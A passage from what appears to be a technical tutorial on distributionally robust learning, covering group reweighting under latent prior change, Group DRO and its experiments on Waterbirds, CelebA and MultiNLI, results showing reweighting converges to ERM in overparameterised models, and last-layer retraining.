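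Whether a shift fits the assumption can depend on how the groups are defined. If the groups are places of origin, the shift in the car data violates it, because the training data contained no cars from the test origins. The method instead inferred hidden groups from the data, and the lower errors suggest that a change in their proportions describes the shift usefully.

If the test proportions are known, the modeller can weight each group by $q(z)/p(z)$. If they are unknown but unlabelled test inputs are available, the modeller may be able to infer them from the inputs. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* gives the example of a spam filter: if most incoming emails contain words typical of spam, the share of spam is unlikely to be zero. Worst-case training is for a modeller who has neither kind of information. Hu and colleagues assume that this modeller can only bound how far the proportions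 might move.

### Choosing the groups

Hu and colleagues leave the grouping to the user, who is expected to know something about how the data might shift. The simplest choice is to group by class. Users can also group more finely by subcategory, such as influenza types A, B and C within the class "flu", or by time or place of collection, on the assumption that data from the same situation will become more or less common together.

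*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* describes several situations of this kind. A retailer may buy the same product from several factories, and each factory's share depends on the supply chain. Traffic on a university's network varies over the year because different groups of students are present at different times.

The assumption is more plausible when the groups are finer. If a hospital's patients become older on average, the distribution within the group "this hospital" changes, but the distributions within "younger patients at this hospital" and "older patients at this hospital" may not.

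However, finer groups also bring back the problems of free reweighting, partly because chance spreads errors unevenly across small groups. Classifier B misclassifies 6% of both the majority and the minority. If its 60 errors fall at random across 100 groups of ten cases, some groups will contain none and others two or three. An adversary who may reweight these groups within a Pearson ball of radius 0.5 can then raise the measured risk to about 11%, although B's true risk is 6% in every group.

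The effect of group weights also depends on whether the groups' inputs overlap. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* observes that groups are easiest to tell apart when they do not overlap, and that modelling the shift is then least important, because each input comes from only one group. A sufficiently flexible model with plenty of data could then make the best prediction for every group, whatever the weights. Group weights change the best classifier only when the best prediction for the same input differs between groups or the model is too simple to predict well for all of them.

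### One weight per group

Under latent prior change, the ratio between the test and training distributions depends only on the group:

$$\frac{q(x,y,z)}{p(x,y,z)} = \frac{q(z)\,p(x,y \mid z)}{p(z)\,p(x,y \mid z)} = \frac{q(z)}{p(z)} = w(z).$$

The f-divergence between the two distributions therefore reduces to a sum over groups, $\sum_z p(z) f(w(z))$. Write $R_z(\theta)$ for the model's risk on group $z$. Hu and colleagues define the *structural adversarial risk* as

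$$R_{\text{s-adv}}(\theta) = \sup_{w} \sum_z p(z)\, w(z)\, R_z(\theta),$$

where the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_z p(z) f(w(z)) \le \delta, \qquad \sum_z p(z) w(z) = 1, \qquad w(z) \ge 0.$$

On a training set, $p(z)$ becomes the group's share of the examples and $R_z$ its average loss.

At the same radius, this risk is never higher than the risk under free reweighting. If the adversary gives the groups weights $w(z)$, an input-label pair $(x,y)$ receives the average weight $r(x,y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x,y)\, w(z)$. Because $f$ is convex, $f(r)$ is at most the corresponding average of $f(w(z))$, so the reweighted distribution of inputs and labels lies inside the ordinary f-divergence ball.

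With the new objective, robust training can select a different classifier from ordinary training, because the proofs that equate the two no longer apply. The worst-case 0-1 risk now depends on how errors are spread over the groups, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have very different structural risks.

The argument about unlimited data and unrestricted models fails too. In the two-clinic example, an adversary with one weight per clinic can't move weight from healthy patients to ill ones with the same symptoms without also changing the weight of everyone else at the clinics.

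Most patients with these symptoms are healthy at the second clinic, so "healthy" becomes the better prediction once that clinic supplies more than half of the data. Raising its share from 10% to half requires a Pearson radius of at least $0.4^2/(0.1 \times 0.9) \approx 1.78$. The adversary will increase the share only if the model's average loss over all patients, not just those with these symptoms, is higher at the second clinic.

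### Average risk plus the spread between groups

For the Pearson divergence, Hu and colleagues write the structural risk as the sum of two terms:

$$R_{\text{s-adv}}(\theta) = R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\; \sigma(\theta), \qquad \sigma(\theta) = \sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\big(R_z(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2}.$$

The formula adds to the ordinary risk a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the group risks. To derive it, note that the weights average to 1, so the adversary's gain over the ordinary risk is

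$$\sum_z p(z)\,(w(z) - 1)\,(R_z - R).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$. The adversary attains the maximum with weights

$$w(z) = 1 + \sqrt{\delta}\;\frac{R_z - R}{\sigma}.$$

The same argument gave the worst case for individual examples, with the variance of the losses in place of the variance of the group risks. The variance of the losses equals the variance between the group risks plus the average variance within the groups. Free reweighting penalises both, whereas group reweighting penalises only the variance between groups.

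Classifiers A and B show the effect of this assumption. A makes 50 errors, all among the 100 minority cases. B misclassifies 6% of the minority cases and 6% of the 900 majority cases. The table gives their scores at $\delta = 0.5$.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all cases | 5% | 6% |
| Variance between groups | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Average variance within groups | 0.0250 | 0.0564 |
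| Worst-case risk, reweighting single examples | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| Worst-case risk, reweighting groups | 15.6% | 6% |

B performs much better than A under group reweighting. Against A, the adversary gives each minority case a weight of 3.12 and each majority case a weight of 0.76, which raises the minority's share from 10% to 31%. A misclassifies half of that share, which gives the 15.6% error rate.

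B is better than A at all but very small radii. A's risk is half of the minority's share, so B is better whenever that share can exceed 12%, which takes a Pearson radius of only about 0.0044. At smaller radii A is better, as it should be if the proportions barely change.

The decomposition holds only while the weights stay non-negative. Hu and colleagues say that $\delta$ must be "not so large", but the limit also depends on which group has the higher risk. A third classifier misclassifies 10% of the majority and none of the minority. Its ordinary risk is 9% and $\sigma$ is 0.03, so at $\delta = 0.5$ the formula gives 11.1%. No mixture of the two groups can have a risk above 10%, and the formula exceeds that only because it gives the minority a weight of −1.12. When the weights are constrained to be non-negative, the adversary gives the minority zero weight, and the structural risk is 10%.

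### How far a radius of 0.5 reaches

A radius is hard to judge until one translates it into proportions. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the training data, the Pearson ball allows it to grow to

$$p + \sqrt{\delta\, p\,(1-p)},$$

or to 1 if this is larger. The KL ball has no such simple formula, but one can find the limit numerically. The table gives the largest possible test share at $\delta = 0.5$.

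| Share of the training data | Largest share, Pearson | Largest share, KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% | 22% |

The same value of $\delta$ allows a much larger shift under the KL divergence than under the Pearson divergence. For classifier A, the structural risk at $\delta = 0.5$ is 15.6% with the Pearson divergence and about 25% with the KL divergence. Hu and colleagues explain that the Pearson divergence penalises large weights quadratically, which makes it hard for the adversary to concentrate on a few small groups. They suggest that users choose the KL divergence if they expect a concentrated shift.

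Small groups get the least protection in absolute terms. At $\delta = 0.5$ under the Pearson divergence, a group that makes up 1% of the training data can count for at most 8% of the objective, so a model may fail on it completely without much effect on the structural risk. Even fairly ordinary shifts can fall outside the ball. The shift in Kim and colleagues' simulation, from shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% to equal shares, has a KL divergence of 0.51 and a Pearson divergence of 1.78, so both balls exclude it at the same $\delta$, though the KL ball only narrowly.

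### Training

Each step of the algorithm has three parts:

1. Compute the average loss $\hat R_s$ of every group $s$ under the current model.
2. Find the weights $w_s$ that the adversary would choose for these losses.
3. Hold the weights fixed and move the parameters against the gradient of the weighted loss.

Holding the weights fixed is legitimate because of Danskin's theorem, a standard result about functions defined as a maximum. If the adversary has a single best choice of weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient at those weights:

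$$\nabla_\theta \hat R_{\text{s-adv}}(\theta) = \frac1N \sum_{s} n_s\, w_s\, \nabla_\theta \hat R_s(\theta),$$

where $n_s$ is the number of examples in group $s$.

For the Pearson divergence, the weights come from the formula in the decomposition. For the KL divergence they grow exponentially with a group's loss:

$$w_s = \frac{N\, e^{\hat R_s/\gamma}}{\sum_t n_t\, e^{\hat R_t/\gamma}}.$$

The smaller $\gamma$ is, the more the weight concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. The program does a binary search for the value of $\gamma$ that uses up the whole radius. This takes negligible time compared with computing the losses and gradients of the individual examples.

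With only two groups, the radius fixes the weights regardless of the size of the gap between the losses. Suppose a minority of 10% has an average loss of 1.2 and the majority has 0.2. At a KL radius of 0.5, $\gamma$ is about 0.46, and the minority receives half of the weight. If the losses were 0.21 and 0.20, $\gamma$ would be a hundred times smaller, but the minority would still receive half. If the minority's loss then fell just below the majority's, its weight would drop to zero. The objective therefore has a kink where the two losses are equal. The best robust model often lies at this kink, so the step size has to shrink during training.

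Hu and colleagues also bound the error from training on a finite sample of $N$ examples. For models that are linear in their parameters, and under some technical conditions, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$. The usual rate for such models is $N^{-1/2}$. Halving the error takes sixteen times as much data at the $N^{-1/4}$ rate, compared with four times as much at the usual rate.

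The slow convergence rate in the proof comes from estimating the group proportions, which determine the weights the adversary may use. The modeller estimates these proportions from the sample with an error of order $N^{-1/2}$. A small error in the set of permitted weights can move the adversary's best choice by as much as the square root of that error, which is of order $N^{-1/4}$. The resulting upper bound covers a wide range of divergences, and Hu and colleagues say that analysing one particular divergence might recover the usual rate.

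### Experiments on eight datasets

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, free reweighting and group reweighting on eight datasets with between 748 and 70,000 examples. Six came from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. The other two were MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and 20 Newsgroups (messages from online discussion groups). All the models were linear and trained with cross-entropy loss. They set the radius to 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

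In one set of experiments, the groups were the classes. In another, Hu and colleagues merged classes in four of the datasets and used the original classes, now subcategories, as the groups. On MNIST, for example, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the groups were the ten digits. The table shows some of the results with the KL divergence, given as 0-1 loss in percent.

| Dataset and groups | Average error: ordinary | Average error: free | Average error: group | Structural risk: ordinary | Structural risk: free | Structural risk: group |
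|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Phishing, classes | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Blood, classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Satimage, classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Satimage, subcategories | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| MNIST, subcategories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

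Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, is close to the ideal case. Group reweighting lowered average accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and the structural risk by 11.3 points. After reweighting, the gap between the average error and the structural risk is only 0.4 points, so the two classes must have almost the same error rate. On Phishing, reweighting did not reduce average accuracy, and the structural risk still fell a little.

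The clearest failure is on Satimage, with its classes as the groups. The average error rose by seven points and the structural risk did not fall, even though the training objective, measured in cross-entropy, improved slightly from 1.41 to 1.38. Group weights prevent individual errors from being singled out, but the model is still trained on one loss and tested on another.

On Satimage's subcategories, the structural risk fell from 62.1% to 50.5%, but much of the model's robustness came from avoiding confident predictions. This is a two-class problem, so tossing a coin would give a risk of 50%. The model's cross-entropy was about 0.68 on average and 0.69 in the structural worst case. A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on every example. Such a model is useless but perfectly robust, because its losses are all equal and an adversary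 has nothing to exploit. The trained model was not quite that bad, since its average error was 40.7%.

Free reweighting did poorly in these comparisons. With the KL divergence and classes as groups, it had a lower structural risk than ordinary training on only two of the eight datasets. With subcategories as groups, it did worse than ordinary training on all four datasets.

With the Pearson divergence, the gains from group reweighting were generally smaller. On Satimage with classes as groups, the structural risk now fell from 33.7% to 32.0%. On 20 Newsgroups, group reweighting raised the average error from 28.8% to 33.7% and lowered the structural risk only from 37.9% to 37.5%. On the letter-recognition data with subcategories, both the average error and the structural risk rose.

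The decomposition shows how large a shift must be before such a trade is worthwhile. On 20 Newsgroups, the penalty for the spread between groups is 9.1 points for ordinary training and 3.8 for group reweighting at $\delta = 0.5$, and it scales with $\sqrt\delta$. The two models have equal worst-case risk at a radius of about 0.43, and the ordinary model is more robust at any smaller radius. On Adult, the risks are equal at a radius of only about 0.07. These figures compare models trained for a radius of 0.5, and a model trained for a smaller radius might well do better at that radius.

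### Testing on the assumed shift

Hu and colleagues used the same groups, divergence and radius in evaluation as in training. Their test data were a random part of the original dataset, which they then reweighted in the worst permitted way, so latent prior change held by construction. Of the three methods they compared, only group reweighting was trained for the measure used in the comparison, and they acknowledge that its advantage was expected.

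The experiments show that a model can usually learn to resist changes in group proportions on new data from the same groups, that what it gives up in return varies greatly between datasets, and that the gain sometimes fails to appear even under ideal conditions. They do not test whether real shifts consist of changed proportions. To find out, one would have to train on data from some periods or places, test on data from others, and choose the groups and the radius beforehand. The merged classes are a weak substitute because nobody has a practical reason to expect the digit 4 to become more common among even numbers.

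### The same set in policy learning

The assumption has spread beyond prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, uses it for choosing whom to treat, for instance which welfare recipients should receive job training. A policy $\pi$ assigns 1 to people who should receive the treatment and 0 to the rest. If $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of the treatment on people with characteristics $x$, the advantage of the policy in group $g$ is

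$$A_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[(2\pi(x) - 1)\,\tau(x)\right].$$

Treating people who benefit raises the advantage, and so does not treating people whom the treatment would harm. Mandal then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case advantage:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\pi' :\, D_f(\pi' \| \hat\pi) \le \rho} \; \sum_{g=1}^{k} \pi'_g\, A_g(\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ stands for the observed group shares, $\pi'$ for the new ones and $\rho$ for the radius. This is the set of Hu and colleagues with a different quantity inside it.

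The new difficulty is that nobody observes $\tau(x)$, because each person in the data either received the treatment or did not. Mandal estimates it by combining a model of the outcomes with a model of who received the treatment. The resulting bound on the policy's shortfall has two parts. One comes from the estimated treatment effects and is largest for groups with little data, because the adversary can increase their shares. If the error in a group shrinks with the square root of its size, a group of 100 people contributes ten times as much per unit of weight as a group of 10,000, so Mandal advises collecting more data from minority groups. The other part grows with the number of groups $k$ and shrinks with the total sample size $n$, roughly as $\sqrt{k \log k / n}$.

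This rate is faster than the $N^{-1/4}$ of Hu and colleagues, but the two results are not directly comparable. Mandal bounds the loss in worst-case advantage rather than the error in the parameters, and centres the set on the observed shares, so there is no error from estimating the true shares.

The paper's experiment does not test the group version. Mandal generated data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, trained policies on three counties using uncertainty sets that reweight individual people, and tested them on three other counties. Better-educated people benefited more from the treatment in the training counties and less in the test counties. No mixture of the training counties produces the test counties' pattern, so the shift violates latent prior change with counties as groups. Mandal reports that the policy trained with CVaR did better than the ordinary one in test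 counties such as Alameda and Butte, but changed proportions cannot explain that result.

### Choosing the radius

Hu and colleagues suggest using $\delta$ to adjust the trade-off between the two terms of the decomposition. Cross-validation can estimate both the average risk and the spread between groups, so a user can increase $\delta$ during training until the spread is small enough or too much average accuracy is lost. This shows how much average accuracy the user gives up for robustness, but not how much robustness is needed, since the training data come from a single distribution and contain no information about how far the next one will be from it.

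Mandal leaves the radius open but suggests basing it on a small sample from the target population or on the differences already visible between sites. Past records of the group shares would also work. If a group has averaged 10% of the data and has never exceeded 20%, a Pearson radius of $0.1^2/0.09 \approx 0.11$ is enough to cover its history. This is well below the 0.5 in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

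Some recent work replaces the radius with a penalty. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) lets the adversary choose any group shares $\pi'$ but subtracts $\lambda$ times their KL divergence from equal shares. The adversary's best choice is then proportional to $e^{R_g/\lambda}$, the same exponential form as before, but the user fixes $\lambda$, so no search is needed. The shares also return gradually to equality as the groups' losses approach each other, whereas an adversary with a fixed radius uses all of it however small the difference. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyses a similar penalty for a broader family of f-divergences, in the simple case of a single neuron, and measures performance by the loss on the worst group.

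The reference point of the penalty or ball matters as much as its strength. With a very large $\lambda$, the speech method gives every group the same weight, which matches ordinary training only if the groups are equally large. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) also uses equal shares as its default centre, but limits the Euclidean distance from them. Centring the set on the training shares makes sense if the test data will probably resemble the training data, while equal shares are better if the training proportions only reflect how the data were collected. A modeller who trusts neither centre can let the adversary choose any proportions, so that only the worst group's loss counts.

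## Training for the worst group

An adversary who may choose any mixture of the known groups has the uncertainty set

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

Group DRO is distributionally robust optimisation over this set. The permitted weight vectors $q$ form a *simplex* (a triangle if there are three groups), and each of its corners puts all the weight on one group. The model's risk under a mixture is $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, which is linear in $q$. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight sits there. The maximum therefore lies at a corner:

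$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \max_{g} R_g(\theta).$$

Group DRO thus minimises the worst-group risk, and a bound on that risk also holds for every mixture of the groups.

Hu and colleagues had already studied reweighting by group, but the standard version for neural networks comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

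### What changes without a radius

The structural adversarial risk equals the worst-group risk once the radius is large enough for the smallest group to make up the whole test set. If that group makes up a share $p$ of the training data, the Pearson radius must be at least $(1-p)/p$. This is 9 for a 10% group and 99 for a 1% group, far above the 0.5 that Hu and colleagues used.

Rare groups now count as much as common ones. A group with 1% of the data can make up the whole objective, whereas at that radius it could make up at most 8%. The modeller also no longer has to guess how far the group proportions will shift.

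A drawback of Group DRO is that it doesn't use what the modeller knows about the group proportions. Even if a group has never exceeded 2% of the cases, the method still allows for a test set made up entirely of that group. Improvements outside the worst group also don't change the objective, so a model with risks of 20% and 1% on two groups scores the same as one with 20% on both. A group that is hard for every model can therefore dominate training.

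Some current versions soften the objective as the speech method does, by penalising the adversary for moving away from equal weights. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use the penalty $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert q - \frac1K \mathbf{1} \rVert^2$. Researchers usually train one model for each of several values of $\eta$ and keep the best. Shen and colleagues instead learn $\eta$ together with the model, by minimising the worst-group loss on validation data.

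### The algorithm

One could compute every group's loss at each step and train on the worst group only, but this is slow on large datasets and can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group instead. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for all groups, and then an example $(x, y)$ from that group.
2. Raise the group's weight exponentially with the loss on that example: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\, \ell(g_\theta(x), y)\big)$.
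3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(g_\theta(x), y)$.

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples rather than one.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.2 and 0.2, and $\eta_q = 0.1$. After ten visits to each group, the ratio of the weights is $e^{0.1 \times 10 \times (1.2 - 0.2)} = e$, so the harder group has 73% of the weight. After thirty visits it has 95%. If training then makes the two losses equal, the weights stop changing, and the harder group loses weight only when its loss falls below the other's. Because the weights depend on the losses accumulated so far, they change gradually, without the sudden jumps of an adversary with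 a fixed radius.

Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra work changed the running time by less than 5%. For convex losses, they also proved that the worst-group risk of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Their bound on the remaining error grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups $K$. In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) improved this bound by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{K}$, which is 8 for 64 groups. Their algorithm draws each group with a probability equal to its current weight, so it spends fewer steps on groups that the model already handles well. They also proved that no algorithm can beat their best rate by more than a constant factor. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

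### Groups made from a label and a spurious attribute

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that links an input feature to the label in most of the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

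A classifier that uses only the background correctly classifies about 95% of such data, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Misclassifying all 56 examples in the smallest group lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

The groups have to combine the label with the attribute. If they were defined by label alone, the background classifier would have an error rate of 5% in each and would look fair. If they were defined by background alone, its error rates would be roughly 2% on land and 15% on water, because the birds it gets wrong are rare against either background. An error rate of 100% shows up only when the data is split into the four combinations of label and background.

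Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets with the same structure. In CelebA, the label is blond or dark hair and the attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of 162,770 examples. In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the label is whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", which is common in contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. The smallest of the six groups, in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

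### When the network fits all of the training data

Large neural networks can classify every training example correctly and drive the average training loss almost to zero. Group DRO then has nothing to work with. Write $\hat R$ for the average training loss, $\hat R_g$ for the average loss in group $g$, and $p_g$ for the group's share of the training data. No loss is negative, so $\hat R \ge p_g \hat R_g$, and therefore

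$$\hat R_g \le \frac{\hat R}{p_g}.$$

In Waterbirds, if the average loss is 0.0001, the loss in the smallest group is at most 0.0086. A model that is nearly optimal for ordinary training is therefore also nearly optimal for Group DRO. Giving all examples in a group the same weight cannot prevent this, because almost no loss is left to reduce in any group.

Such a network can still fail badly on new examples from a small group, since it may have memorised 56 waterbirds on land and learned little about others. A group's *generalisation gap* is its test loss minus its training loss. Group DRO minimises the worst group's training loss, which helps at test time only if the gap is small.

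### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019 with ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both of which had already gone through pretraining on other data. Much larger models have since replaced them, but these results still serve as the reference point for the method. They trained each network in up to three ways:

- with standard regularisation and until it fitted the training data, which took 300 passes through the data on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA;
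- with a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so keeps the parameters small, with $\lambda$ at 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual value;
- with early stopping, after one pass through the data for images and three for text.

The table gives accuracy on test data in percent. The average accuracy weights the groups by their shares of the training data.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: Group DRO |
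|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
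| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, and on CelebA and MultiNLI they had similarly poor test accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, Group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy by 17 points, far more than the sampling error of about two points, so Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that it brings no improvement in this setting is not quite right. Although the two objectives have nearly the same minimisers, training on them can still lead to different ones.

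Regularisation stops the network from fitting every training example, so the training method affects which ones it gets right. With a strong $\ell_2$ penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training fit the smallest group poorly and classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. With early stopping, the ordinarily trained model had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the scores of a classifier that uses only the background. On MultiNLI, the strong penalty did not improve BERT's worst-group accuracy.

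The 63-point gap between the two methods on Waterbirds under the strong penalty overstates the benefit, because the penalty also made ordinary training much worse. Tuning each method separately gives a fairer comparison.

### Adjusting for group size

Even under strong regularisation, the smallest group in Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, while the largest had a gap of 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the expected gap to each group's training loss:

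$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the user tunes. The square root comes from standard bounds on the generalisation gap, which shrink at this rate as the sample grows. With $C = 2$, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The adversary will therefore keep choosing the smallest group until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than that of the largest group. In ordinary training, the allowance would not affect the result because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

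With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less, the worst group gained only 1.1 points. Too large a $C$ also does harm. Setting $C = 4$ on Waterbirds improved results for the small groups but worsened them for the large ones.

### Is the adversary needed?

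Drawing examples equally often from every group also protects rare groups, and it needs no adversary. Sagawa and colleagues tuned this balanced sampling and the other two methods, then compared them. The table gives their test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Average: ordinary | Average: balanced | Average: Group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: balanced | Worst group: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
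| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's improvement in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO gained a further 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, only about one and a half to two times the sampling error of the difference. The clear evidence for using an adversary comes from MultiNLI, where Group DRO gained 11 points while balanced sampling did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Equal weights are right only if the groups are about equally hard to learn, whereas Group DRO moves weight away from a group once its loss is low.

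Some other fixed weights might have worked on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, there are always fixed weights for which the Group DRO solution minimises the weighted loss, though finding them requires solving the robust problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO picks the third. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so the third never minimises the weighted loss.

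Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and in Waterbirds they made that set more balanced than the training data. Both choices matter for how well the results carry over to practice. If they had validated on a random fifth of the original data, it would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one mistake would have changed the measured accuracy for that group by about seven points. They acknowledge that tuning on such a set would be noisier.

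The groups need not be exactly right. A further experiment on CelebA replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which produced 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the four original groups, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

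Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) turned the observation about networks that fit every training example into a theorem in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider any method that weights each training example, with weights that may change at every step, and trains by gradient descent on the weighted loss. These methods include balanced sampling, Group DRO and free reweighting.

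The argument is easiest for a linear model $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ with squared error and more parameters than training examples. One step of training with weights $q_i$ and step size $\eta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i \big(\langle\theta, x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\, x_i .$$

Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, whatever the weights. If those inputs are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one parameter vector that fits all the labels exactly. Any method that takes such steps and whose training error goes to zero must therefore converge to that vector.

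For example, suppose a linear model has three parameters that start at zero, and the training inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ with labels 2 and 5. Training moves the first parameter to 2 and the second to 5, and leaves the third at zero. Giving the second example more weight makes the second parameter reach 5 sooner, but the final parameters are still $(2, 5, 0)$.

Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The difference between the reweighted and ordinary networks' predictions goes to zero as the width grows. Classification with the logistic loss is different because the loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. For linear classifiers, the direction of the parameters still converges to the one with the largest margin on the training data, regardless of the example weights.

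The theorems for regression and for linear classifiers require very long training with a small step size, a model that is linear or very wide, and a weight for each example that settles at a positive value. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), the Group DRO weights did settle at positive values, and Group DRO converged to the same parameters as ordinary training and training with balanced weights.

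An $\ell_2$ penalty breaks the equivalence only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit. In regression, if the regularised model's training loss still falls below some small $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ordinary training by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In the digit demonstration, a penalty of 0.1 changed nothing, while a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and gave three different models. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where Group DRO helped most when the network could not fit all the training data.

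The paper's title claims more than its theorems prove. The theorems describe where training ends if it continues indefinitely, but real networks have limited width, and people stop training them. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets these methods beat ordinary training on some easy tasks, but they doubt it is a general solution, because benchmarks from around 2021 found little improvement on realistic shifts even with early stopping. Their results also suggest that better pretraining or more data can help where reweighting the examples cannot, because the starting point and the training examples determine where training ends. They suggest that a loss that enforces larger margins for smaller groups can help too.

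### Retraining only the last layer

*Last-layer retraining* is an alternative to Group DRO that first trains the network in the ordinary way and then refits only its final linear layer on held-out data. Its best-performing form, deep feature reweighting, uses the same number of held-out examples from every group. It needs group labels only for the held-out data, whereas Group DRO needs them for the whole training set. The approach assumes that ordinary training already learns the useful features, such as the shape of a bird, and errs only in giving too much weight to the background.

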